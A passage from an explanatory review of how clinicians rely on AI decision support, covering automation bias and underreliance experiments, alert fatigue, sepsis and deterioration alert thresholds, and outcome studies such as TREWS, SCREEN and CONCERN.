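| Switch in 13 disagreements chosen at random | 8.1 | 4.9 | 41% | 59% | 73.3% |
| The clinicians in the example | 9 | 4 | 45% | 67% | 75% |
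| Always switch | 20 | 12 | 100% | 0% | 78% |
| Switch only when the AI is right | 20 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The clinicians gained 5 points from the AI, mostly from a general readiness to agree with it. When they disagreed, the AI was right more often than the clinician (20 cases compared with 12), so switching to the AI's answer at random would have gained 3.3 points, and telling good advice from bad added only the other 1.7.

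Adding RAIR and RSR gives a quick check for discrimination. If a clinician switches without regard to whether the AI is right, they will switch equally often in both kinds of disagreement, and the sum will be 100%. In the example the sum is 112%, a sign of weak discrimination. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study reached 129%, with both rates at about 64%. Schemmer and colleagues' participants who saw no explanations had an RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. The sum is only 101%, so these participants were about as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice, and did not accept much of either. Schemmer and colleagues, however, read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

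The 15-point shortfall between the observed 75% and the ideal 90% combines the two losses that Guo and colleagues distinguish. Clinicians who made 13 switches, all in the right cases, would have reached 83%, so 7 points are due to switching too seldom and 8 to switching in the wrong cases. Encouraging clinicians to trust the AI more addresses only the first loss, and clinicians who trusted it completely would reach only 78%. The ideal 90% assumes perfect hindsight, so a realistic target would be lower.

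The two rates describe clinicians' behaviour separately from the mix of cases, so a hospital can use them to estimate what would happen with a different mix. Suppose clinicians with the same rates used a weaker AI, and that in every 100 cases only the AI was right in 8 and only the clinician was right in 20. The clinicians would make 3.6 good switches and 6.7 bad ones, so the AI would lower their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The same calculation can correct for a test that included too many AI errors. But it assumes that clinicians would respond to a given piece of advice in the same way whatever the AI's overall error rate.

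Both rates give a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. If one does more harm, the hospital should calculate the rates separately for patients with and without the disease. Otherwise, a high RAIR could come mostly from clinicians accepting the AI's correct finding that a patient is healthy.

### Experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on overreliance in medical imaging. The 27 radiologists in the study assigned mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category.

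| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. Accuracy fell in every group when it was wrong, and the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those mammograms right. Because every reading came with a suggestion, the experiment did not measure how the radiologists would have done alone. Some would have chosen the wrong category anyway, so the difference between the columns overstates how many people the suggestions misled.

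A later experiment on brain scans included the missing comparison with unaided reading. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false markings as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Experience seems to have protected readers more here than in mammography, but nine people are too few to establish how much.

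Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found an even sharper contrast. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, trainees made no correct decisions, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. But the study had only 21 participants, and its percentages imply that only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion. A more informative finding is that participants were highly confident whether or not the AI was right, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the errors.

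Larger studies also find harm from wrong advice. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) describes an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Correct AI recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and incorrect ones lowered accuracy. Clinicians with more work experience were less susceptible to incorrect recommendations.

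Wrong AI advice can still mislead physicians who have been trained to evaluate it. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was also correct less often (76.1% compared with 90.5%).

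Only half the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points. The physicians had not been told to use the AI, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot separate the two parts of the 14-point difference. The difference combines correct answers that physicians gave up because of the AI, which is overreliance, with correct answers that they would have needed good advice to reach. Even a physician who recognised and ignored a wrong recommendation would still have lacked the help that the other group got. Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to automation bias, which is more than the design can show.

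Sánchez (2026) reviews much of this evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right about the size of the harm, but the evidence that wrong advice can change clinicians' minds is much stronger. Wrong advice did so in the aneurysm experiment, which compared readers with themselves, and in Chanda and colleagues' study, where physicians had already recorded the right answer.

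### Experiments in which clinicians rejected right advice

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They combined six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals, covering knee MRI, spinal X-rays, electrocardiograms and three kinds of endoscopy. Participants always gave their own diagnosis before seeing advice from an AI that was right in 78% to 80% of cases, then gave a final diagnosis.

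Cabitza and colleagues found that the AI helped only a little, with an average gain of 2 percentage points according to their abstract and 3.5 in their pooled analysis. Participants who disagreed with the AI kept their first answer 72% of the time. They sometimes accepted wrong advice, but they rejected correct advice much more often.

Cabitza and colleagues report these errors as log-odds ratios, which can be converted approximately into the two rates described above. On average, participants accepted correct advice in about a third of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in more than four-fifths of the cases where they had been right. The rates add up to about 115%, so these clinicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but their main problem was that they were too reluctant to change their minds.

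The average combines very different results from different tasks. Radiologists reading knee MRIs accepted correct advice in only about 15% of the cases where they needed it, and gained 1 point in accuracy. Orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays accepted it in roughly three-quarters of such cases and gained 9 points, although that experiment had seven participants and 12 images.

The paper's main measure makes clinicians' reliance on the AI look worse than it was. Cabitza and colleagues calculate an "appropriate reliance" score, which averaged 28%, and classify it as poor. The score is the share of all cases in which the clinician responded appropriately, including cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. When they agreed, the response counts as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence then rose when both were right or fell when both were wrong. The AI contradicted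 the clinician's first answer in 27% of cases, so clinicians who handled every disagreement correctly but never changed their confidence would have scored about 27%.

Radiologists have also rejected useful advice when reading chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied the information professional radiologists received. Giving them the patient's clinical context improved their performance, but giving them the AI's predictions did not, on average. The paper attributes this to two mistakes radiologists made when combining the AI's prediction with their own reading.

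The first mistake is giving the AI's prediction too little weight, and the second is treating it as independent of what the radiologist has already seen. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies those odds by six, which raises the probability to 40%. The AI then flags pneumonia, and its flag alone would also multiply the odds by six. If the two readings were independent, the probability would now be 80%. But if the AI responded to exactly the same shadow, its flag adds nothing and the probability is still 40%. The correct probability is usually between these two. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent evidence will be too certain when the AI agrees, and can still give the AI too little weight when it disagrees.

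RAIR and RSR exclude cases where the clinician initially agrees with the AI, so they would miss the overconfidence. Researchers can detect it by asking clinicians for a probability before and after they see the AI's output. If that probability rises from 40% to 80%, a doctor may start a drug that the patient does not need.

Help from language models can go unused too. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model scored 92% on its own. The gap between 76% and 92% could have arisen because physicians rejected right answers, asked the model questions that did not bring them out, or did not ask at all. Only the first is underreliance in the sense that RAIR measures.

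Clinicians can also respond to AI in opposite ways, which an average can hide. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined 140 radiologists across 15 chest X-ray tasks, using the same experimental system as Agarwal and colleagues. The effect of AI differed widely between radiologists. Years of experience, subspecialty, familiarity with AI tools and poor performance without AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. Inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists less accurate overall, even though the group on average gave the AI too little weight.

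### Which error is commoner

Part of the dispute is about how to count errors. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians failed to take correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they needed it (36%) and accepted wrong advice in 17 of the 48 cases where they should have resisted it (35%). Underreliance was more than three times as common, even though physicians were about equally prone to both errors, because the language model was usually right when the two disagreed. When an AI is more accurate than its users, underreliance will tend to produce more errors in total even if the users are equally prone to both.

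The same arithmetic helps explain why studies of overreliance find so much of it. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues inserted errors into half of one group's cases. Participants therefore had more opportunities to be misled than clinicians would have with a good AI. But the proportion of wrong answers cannot explain every difference between studies. In the experiments that Cabitza and colleagues combined, participants were much less willing to accept correct advice than the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were.

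The order in which clinicians see the advice probably explains some of the difference. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw the suggestion with the mammogram, so they could adopt it without first forming their own view, whereas Cabitza and colleagues' participants had already recorded an answer and had to overrule it to follow the AI. But Chanda and colleagues' physicians also answered first, and they readily changed their answers when the AI was right, especially when they thought its cited sources supported its advice. Comparing the two orders within one experiment would be more useful than comparing different experiments. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises such an experiment by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Improvement in both groups does not show whether they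 made the same mix of errors.

People seem to adjust their reliance on an AI too little for how often it is wrong. Tajima describes experiments in which lay people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with an AI's help. Those told that the AI was 60% accurate agreed with it about 75% of the time, and those told that it was 95% accurate agreed about 82% of the time. If they accepted wrong answers at those same rates, they would accept about 30 errors per 100 cases from the weaker AI and 4 from the stronger one. People who can recognise some errors would accept fewer, and clinicians judging patients may behave differently. But the calculation suggests that a poor AI can cause a lot of overreliance simply because its users don't adjust enough.

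Experience may help clinicians resist wrong AI advice without increasing their overall benefit from AI. Very experienced readers resisted wrong advice best in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, but Yu and colleagues found that experience did not predict the benefit from AI. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than others, though not consistently. These findings could all be true if experience makes clinicians less willing to change their minds in general. They would then reject more wrong advice and more right advice, with little change in overall accuracy. To test this, researchers would need to report RAIR and RSR separately for each level of experience.

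In most of these experiments, participants also know that a wrong answer to a written case cannot harm a patient. They might therefore check the AI less carefully than they would on a ward, or more carefully because they know that researchers are studying them. They usually have more time as well. Qazi and colleagues allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per case, which is longer than many doctors can spend on a sepsis alert.

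Reader studies also contain far more disease than routine work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms came from women with cancer. In the Swedish MASAI screening trial, which Sánchez describes, radiologists found cancer in 5 to 6.4 of every 1,000 women. A radiologist who expects half the images to show cancer has good reason to take an AI's warning seriously and much less reason to accept its reassurance. When cancer is as rare as it was in MASAI, the opposite is true, so a clinician could be well calibrated in the study and still rely on the AI in the wrong cases at work.

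## Keeping alerts few and useful enough to be read

Researchers in an experiment put the AI's output in front of clinicians, but on a ward the same output is one alert among many, and nobody checks whether the doctor reads it. As alerts increase and most prove uninformative, clinicians pay less attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. Clinicians who have stopped reading alerts can't follow the correct ones, even if they would judge each case well in a test.

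### Why clinicians override alerts

Most research on alert fatigue concerns the messages that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a record. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were sensible. A doctor may know, for example, that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble.

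One study followed 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to 2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and overdue tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One was cognitive overload, in which clinicians get too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it. A hospital should remove uninformative alerts if the cause is overload, and retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

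The results fit overload better, although clinicians with many patients accepted about as many alerts as those with few. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept any given one. Each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, was associated with a 10% lower chance. Repeats made up about 26% of reminders. If the relationship is causal, cutting that share to 6% would raise acceptance from 19% to about 30%.

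The evidence against desensitisation is thinner. Only six new reminders had run long enough to study. The response to one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, peaked early and then declined, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. These clinicians were also receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may already have been paying little attention to them. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Both mechanisms are probably real, but repeats are easier to fix.

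Recent figures on sepsis and deterioration alerts are scattered. A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. In some hospitals, nurses ignored the alarms or switched them off.

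Asking staff how tired they are of alerts can be misleading, because a hospital could easily mistake low fatigue for a sign that its alerts are working. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another reason. But one participant reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.

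### The arithmetic of false alerts

Sepsis is uncommon even in hospital, so a small error rate among patients without it produces many false alerts. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and the model flags 60% of them, or 24. The number of false alerts depends on the model's specificity among the other 960.

| Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | PPV | Alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
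| 83% | 24 | 163 | 13% | 7.8 |
| 96% | 24 | 38 | 39% | 2.6 |

These are the lowest and highest specificities that Wong and colleagues found for version 2 of Epic's model at the same sensitivity. Raising specificity by those 13 points removes more than three-quarters of the false alerts. Raising sensitivity improves PPV much less. If the model detected 80% of cases at a specificity of 83%, PPV would rise only to 16%.

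A nurse who doubts all alerts equally is poorly calibrated, because the nurse discounts true alerts as much as false ones, even though general doubt is accurate when seven alerts in eight are false. Suppose two nurses each receive the 187 alerts in the first row and respond to 62. One distrusts all the alerts equally and responds to every third one, reaching 8 of the 24 patients with sepsis. The other glances at each patient's chart first and responds to 18 true alerts and 44 false ones. Both have an override rate of 67%, but the second nurse reaches more than twice as many patients with sepsis in the same number of visits.

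Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may respond by probability matching, acting on a signal about as often as it proves worthwhile. The model flags 24 of the 40 patients with sepsis at either specificity. A nurse who matched probabilities would respond to 13% of alerts at the lower specificity and reach about 3 of those 24 patients. At the higher specificity, the nurse would respond to 39% and reach about 9. Real staff won't match probabilities this neatly, but the example shows how more false alerts can lead them to reach fewer patients with sepsis, even when the model's sensitivity stays the same.

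### Threshold and display

The simplest way to reduce false alerts is to raise the threshold, but the model then misses more patients. Suppose the hospital in the first row raises it until the model flags 16 patients with sepsis instead of 24, and false alerts fall from 163 to 38. If nurses match probabilities, they respond to 30% of the remaining alerts and reach about 5 patients with sepsis instead of 3. If they respond to every alert, the change does harm, because they reach 16 instead of 24. The better threshold therefore depends on how staff behave, which a hospital can't learn from a silent trial.

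Hospitals have given different weight to staff time in deciding how to set alert thresholds. Johns Hopkins set the threshold for its sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), to catch 80% of past cases at each hospital, and accepted the number of alerts that resulted. According to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, the team at Duke Regional Hospital logged three months of alerts from a model that predicts deterioration and compared them with what happened to the patients. It planned to set the thresholds based on those results and on how many alerts the nurses could handle.

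An alert can interrupt, as a pop-up or a page does, or it can wait in the record until someone looks. An interruption is hard to miss but wastes attention every time it is wrong. A passive alert distracts little when it is wrong, but a busy doctor may not see it for hours. TREWS uses a passive alert, an icon in the clinician's patient list that opens a page with the reasons for the alert when clicked.

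The timing of an alert involves a similar choice. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital using TREWS where, after feedback from clinicians, the system held back each alert until the record showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Waiting should make alerts more believable but lose some of the early warning that a prediction model is meant to provide.

### Who receives the alert

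A bedside nurse knows the patient but also receives alerts from other systems. Duke tried sending bedside nurses an automated alert based on NEWS, a score calculated from vital signs. DIHI reports that it caused alarm fatigue and failed to reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care. Duke's newer model instead pages the charge nurse of a patient response team, about 8.7 times a day at the main hospital. At Duke Raleigh, the nurse who gets the page reviews the chart, makes a brief bedside assessment and calls the rapid response team if the patient is getting worse.

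RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, made a similar choice for the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of serious decline. Becker's Hospital Review reports that RWJBarnabas first adjusted the tool because it was oversensitive, then divided scores into green, yellow and red bands. Red alerts go to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending doctor.

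A small team sees many alerts and may learn when they tend to be right, which a ward nurse with one alert a week can't do. The team also has time set aside to respond, but it requires extra staff, and the person responding has often never met the patient. Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, found in interviews and focus groups that outreach teams available day and night made sepsis alerts more effective. Staff in the same study preferred unintrusive alerts that did not compete with other alert systems.

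### Muting repeat alerts

Because clinicians often ignore repeated alerts, many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it first appears. With a sepsis score, this can hide an important later alert.

When Tuttle and colleagues modelled muting alerts for eight hours after each one in version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alert, and the mute that follows suppresses alerts nearer to onset. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at 2 a.m. and a nurse finds nothing wrong. New blood results push the score up again at 8 a.m., but the mute lasts until 10. Sepsis begins at 11, so the mute has cut a three-hour warning to one hour at best.

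The timing of alerts in these hospitals made the problem worse. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. An eight-hour mute that starts in those two hours ends between the eighth and tenth hour, so it covers most of the first 12 hours, when 72% of sepsis cases began.

This is consistent with the finding that repeated alerts wear clinicians out. A second reminder about the same overdue vaccine contains nothing new, whereas a second sepsis alert may reflect a new laboratory result. The fall in AUROC also somewhat overstates the harm, because it leaves out the benefit of a first alert that leads a nurse to monitor the patient more closely.

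A hospital can base the mute on what staff have already done for the patient. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that RWJBarnabas blocks a page if the patient has had a rapid response or sepsis alert within the past six hours, or is already receiving intensive or comfort care. A mute could also end early if the score rises sharply, although that would bring back some false alerts. Duke mutes alerts for a fixed period, which it lengthened from four hours to six with its nurses' help. Even so, patients at its main hospital whose scores set off a page have averaged nearly three pages per stay.

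### How clinicians responded to TREWS

The most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to sepsis alerts in practice comes from TREWS, which screened 469,419 encounters over two years at five Johns Hopkins hospitals and raised an alert in 31,591 of them. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of these alerts, 73% of them within three hours. Staff kept responding even though only about one alert in four was for a patient who met the researchers' definition of sepsis.

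Clinicians also told true alerts from false ones to a useful degree. Among patients whose alerts they evaluated, they confirmed sepsis in 71% of those who met the definition and in about 25% of those who did not. The real difference may be smaller, because the orders that follow a confirmed alert can make a patient meet the definition.

Clinicians were less likely to evaluate a new alert in time when the unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, as the overload explanation predicts. Those who had recently used the tool were about 22% more likely to evaluate an alert in time. Desensitisation would have the opposite effect, but the result may also reflect that clinicians who like a tool tend to use it more.

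Clinicians dismissed alerts for patients who did have sepsis more often in the evening and at night, and when the patient lacked key symptoms. An alert can help most when the symptoms don't suggest sepsis, so clinicians were relying too little on TREWS in some of the cases where they needed it.

Among patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. In a later analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before any antibiotics, those whose alerts were confirmed promptly were also less likely to die in hospital.

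The TREWS study was a cohort study, although the 2026 commentary calls it a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality. It compared patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed by clinicians with patients whose alerts were not. Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the study can't show what would have happened without TREWS. Doctors probably confirm an alert faster when sepsis is obvious or the shift is quiet, and those patients might have received antibiotics sooner anyway. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but a hospital's records don't capture everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

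### What before-and-after studies can't separate

Most outcome studies compare a hospital before and after it switched on its alerts. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, reviewed sepsis prediction and recognition systems using searches up to August 2023. It found 36 before-and-after studies with no separate comparison group, and only 8 primary studies that qualified for full review.

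Honeyford and colleagues studied four NHS trusts that introduced digital sepsis screening. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four. After the researchers adjusted for changes in patient mix, admission patterns and the existing trend, only one trust still had a statistically significant fall that they could link to the alert. The alerts may have helped a little in the other three, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited them with improvements that were partly under way already.

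COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, has one of the more careful before-and-after studies. The researchers compared the 705 days before nurses in two emergency departments began receiving its alerts with the 145 days after. They used the earlier period to forecast what would have happened without the alerts. In-hospital mortality among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. The rate at which staff completed the standard set of sepsis treatments also rose by 5 percentage points.

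A forecast can allow for trends but not for another change that coincided with the alerts. The earlier period also began in January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. And because the study counted only patients with sepsis, a change in who receives that diagnosis could change the measured mortality. Suppose 11 of every 100 patients with sepsis die. If alerts led doctors to diagnose another 20 patients with milder sepsis, all of whom would have survived anyway, mortality would fall to 9.2% without anyone being better off, a drop almost as large as the reported effect. Nothing suggests that this happened at San Diego on that scale, but mortality among diagnosed patients can't rule it out.

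*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 study of Epic's sepsis model, avoids that problem by counting all inpatients. It covers 101,138 encounters in one health system. After the model became visible to clinicians in August 2024, inpatient mortality was 1.21%, while models trained on earlier data had predicted 1.82%. Antibiotic use was 43.5%, also lower than the predicted 47.0%.

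These results look implausibly good, because a sepsis alert would have had to prevent a third of all expected deaths in the hospital while doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics. The visible period also lasted only four months and had about 111 encounters a day, compared with 195 a day beforehand. Such a large drop suggests that the two periods covered different kinds of patients. The fall in antibiotic use is still mildly reassuring, since an obvious fear is that sepsis alerts lead to overtreatment.

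The RWJBarnabas study, published in NEJM AI in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that their death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% once alerts went straight to rapid response teams. After risk adjustment, the odds of death were 18% lower. Rapid response activations rose from 25.3% of stays to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

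If the extra visits alone explained this, they would have prevented about one death for every three or four additional activations, even using the adjusted figure. Few hospital interventions do that well, so other changes probably contributed. *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, published by the nursing leadership organisation AONL, reports that the health system also introduced a sepsis alert and a review of patient deaths. Becker's Hospital Review adds that the health system was still moving its hospitals onto Epic's record system when it began validating the tool. The researchers credit a combination that included staff education and greater clinical awareness, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" that the notifications drove the reduction in mortality. One senior author told Rutgers Health that the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than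 the algorithm itself.

### Studies with a better comparison

A hospital that can't randomise its alerts can use a regression discontinuity study, which compares outcomes for patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If an alert appears at a score of 60, patients who peak at 59 are probably very similar to those who reach 60, but only the second group gets the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this design to the Epic Deterioration Index in 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. The risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. Patients' measured characteristics did not change abruptly at the threshold, so the two groups were comparable on those characteristics.

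The result applies only to patients near the threshold. Rapid response calls also count as a bad outcome here, whereas the alert at RWJBarnabas was meant to increase them. Fewer calls could mean that ward staff dealt with problems earlier or that they handled the same problems in another way, so deaths would be a clearer measure.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) reports SCREEN, the largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts described here that had mortality as its main outcome. The trial covered 60,055 ward admissions at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts with silent alerts and the wards switch to visible ones in random order. The alert used a simple rule rather than machine learning. It appeared when a patient met two of three criteria: fast breathing,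 low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

In-hospital mortality was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones. After adjustment for the time period and the grouping of patients by ward, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Adjustment was necessary because the visible periods came later, and 11.8% of patients in those periods had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the silent periods. The whole estimated benefit depends on that adjustment being correct.

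It is also unclear whether care changed enough to explain the benefit. Arabi and colleagues estimate one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 in all. Among patients who triggered an alert, the share who received new antibiotics during their stay was 8.6 percentage points higher with visible alerts, or about 370 more patients. About 330 more received early intravenous fluids. Preventing 143 deaths through these treatments would mean saving more than one in three of the additional patients treated. Visible alerts may also have led to earlier treatment or closer observation, which these figures would miss, but the true effect on mortality is probably smaller than 15%.

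Staff in SCREEN read the alerts. Nurses acknowledged them for 73% of the patients who triggered one, and doctors for 72%. Yet only 14% of those patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% when the alerts were silent. This may have been good judgement, since most patients who meet such simple criteria don't have sepsis. Even so, a high acknowledgement rate is weak evidence that care changed.

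The trial also found possible harms. With visible alerts, more patients had an emergency call for cardiac arrest (1.0% compared with 0.6%), more started kidney replacement therapy (4.5% compared with 3.6%) and slightly more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. These differences remained after adjustment, but they are open to the same doubts as the fall in mortality.

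The strongest result for a machine-learning alert comes from CONCERN, which is not a sepsis alert. It predicts deterioration from how nurses monitor their patients, such as checking on someone more often than usual. In a cluster-randomised trial with 60,893 hospital encounters, patients whose care teams saw its output had a 35.6% lower risk of death than those receiving usual care, and their stays were 11.2% shorter. An effect this large needs replicating, but randomisation makes it harder to attribute to other causes than the before-and-after results are.

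### How a mostly false alert can still help

An alert normally leads the clinician to check the chart or visit the bedside before deciding on treatment, so a false alert takes a few minutes of the clinician's time. A PPV of 13% can therefore be acceptable, though it would not be if every alert led straight to antibiotics.

In 10,000 patients with the same rate of sepsis as in the table, the model produces about 1,870 alerts at a specificity of 83%. At ten minutes each, responding to all of them takes some 310 hours. Most of the 240 patients with a true alert are already receiving treatment. If nobody suspected sepsis in 60 of these 240, and earlier treatment saves one in 20 of those 60, the alerts prevent 3 deaths and take roughly 100 hours of staff time per death prevented. At a specificity of 96%, that falls to about 35 hours. The saving of one in 20 is only a guess, but many hospitals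 would accept spending either amount of time to prevent a death.

PPV also understates how many alerts are useful. If a patient's sepsis score rises because he is bleeding, the alert counts as false, but he still needs someone at his bedside. Alerts for general deterioration are less prone to this problem because they don't depend on a particular diagnosis. Before RWJBarnabas began paging its response teams, nearly one in four of its high-risk patients died in hospital, so visits to such patients would rarely have been a waste of time.

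The calculation assumes that staff respond to every alert. If they respond to one in three at random, they spend a third of the time and prevent one death instead of three. General distrust of the alerts therefore reduces time spent and deaths prevented by the same proportion. Clinicians who can tell which alerts are likely to be true do better, but the hardest patients to pick out are the 60 whom nobody suspected of having sepsis. The dismissals at Johns Hopkins suggest that busy doctors will tend to skip the alerts for these patients.

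## Teaching clinicians where the model fails

Clinicians have to know the signs that an alert is likely to be false. They might learn these by working with the model and noticing when it turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, someone has to teach them.

### Why experience teaches slowly

Clinicians can learn from a case only if they find out how it ended. A doctor who starts antibiotics after a sepsis alert at 3 a.m. may go home at 8 and never hear whether the patient had an infection. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) designed a training session for people who work with an AI, and gave feedback only during the session because they did not expect users to get any afterwards.

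Treatment can also hide whether an alert was correct, as it can in validation data. When a patient improves on antibiotics, the doctor often can't tell whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

Clinicians also see only the results of what they chose to do. A surgeon who believes that postoperative sepsis alerts are worthless will order few cultures in response, so he will rarely find the infections that would prove him wrong.

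Even with perfect feedback, clinicians would take a long time to learn where a model fails. Suppose a model's alerts are right 13% of the time in surgical patients and 26% of the time in medical patients. An observer would need about 145 alerts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. A ward nurse who gets one alert a week, split evenly between the two groups, would need more than five and a half years to see that many. After about seven months she would have seen 15 of each kind, and there would still be a one in four chance that the surgical alerts had been right at least as often as the medical ones.

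A hospital can reach 290 alerts much sooner by pooling its records. At the earlier example's rate of 187 alerts per 1,000 patients, that would take about 1,550 patients. Clinicians can form a useful hunch without statistical proof, and they can sometimes see why an alert was false. But a hunch based on a few memorable patients could easily be wrong.

### Physicians who saw every outcome

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that most physicians failed to learn that an AI was wrong, even with immediate feedback on every patient. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. The AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and learned whether the patient had recovered.

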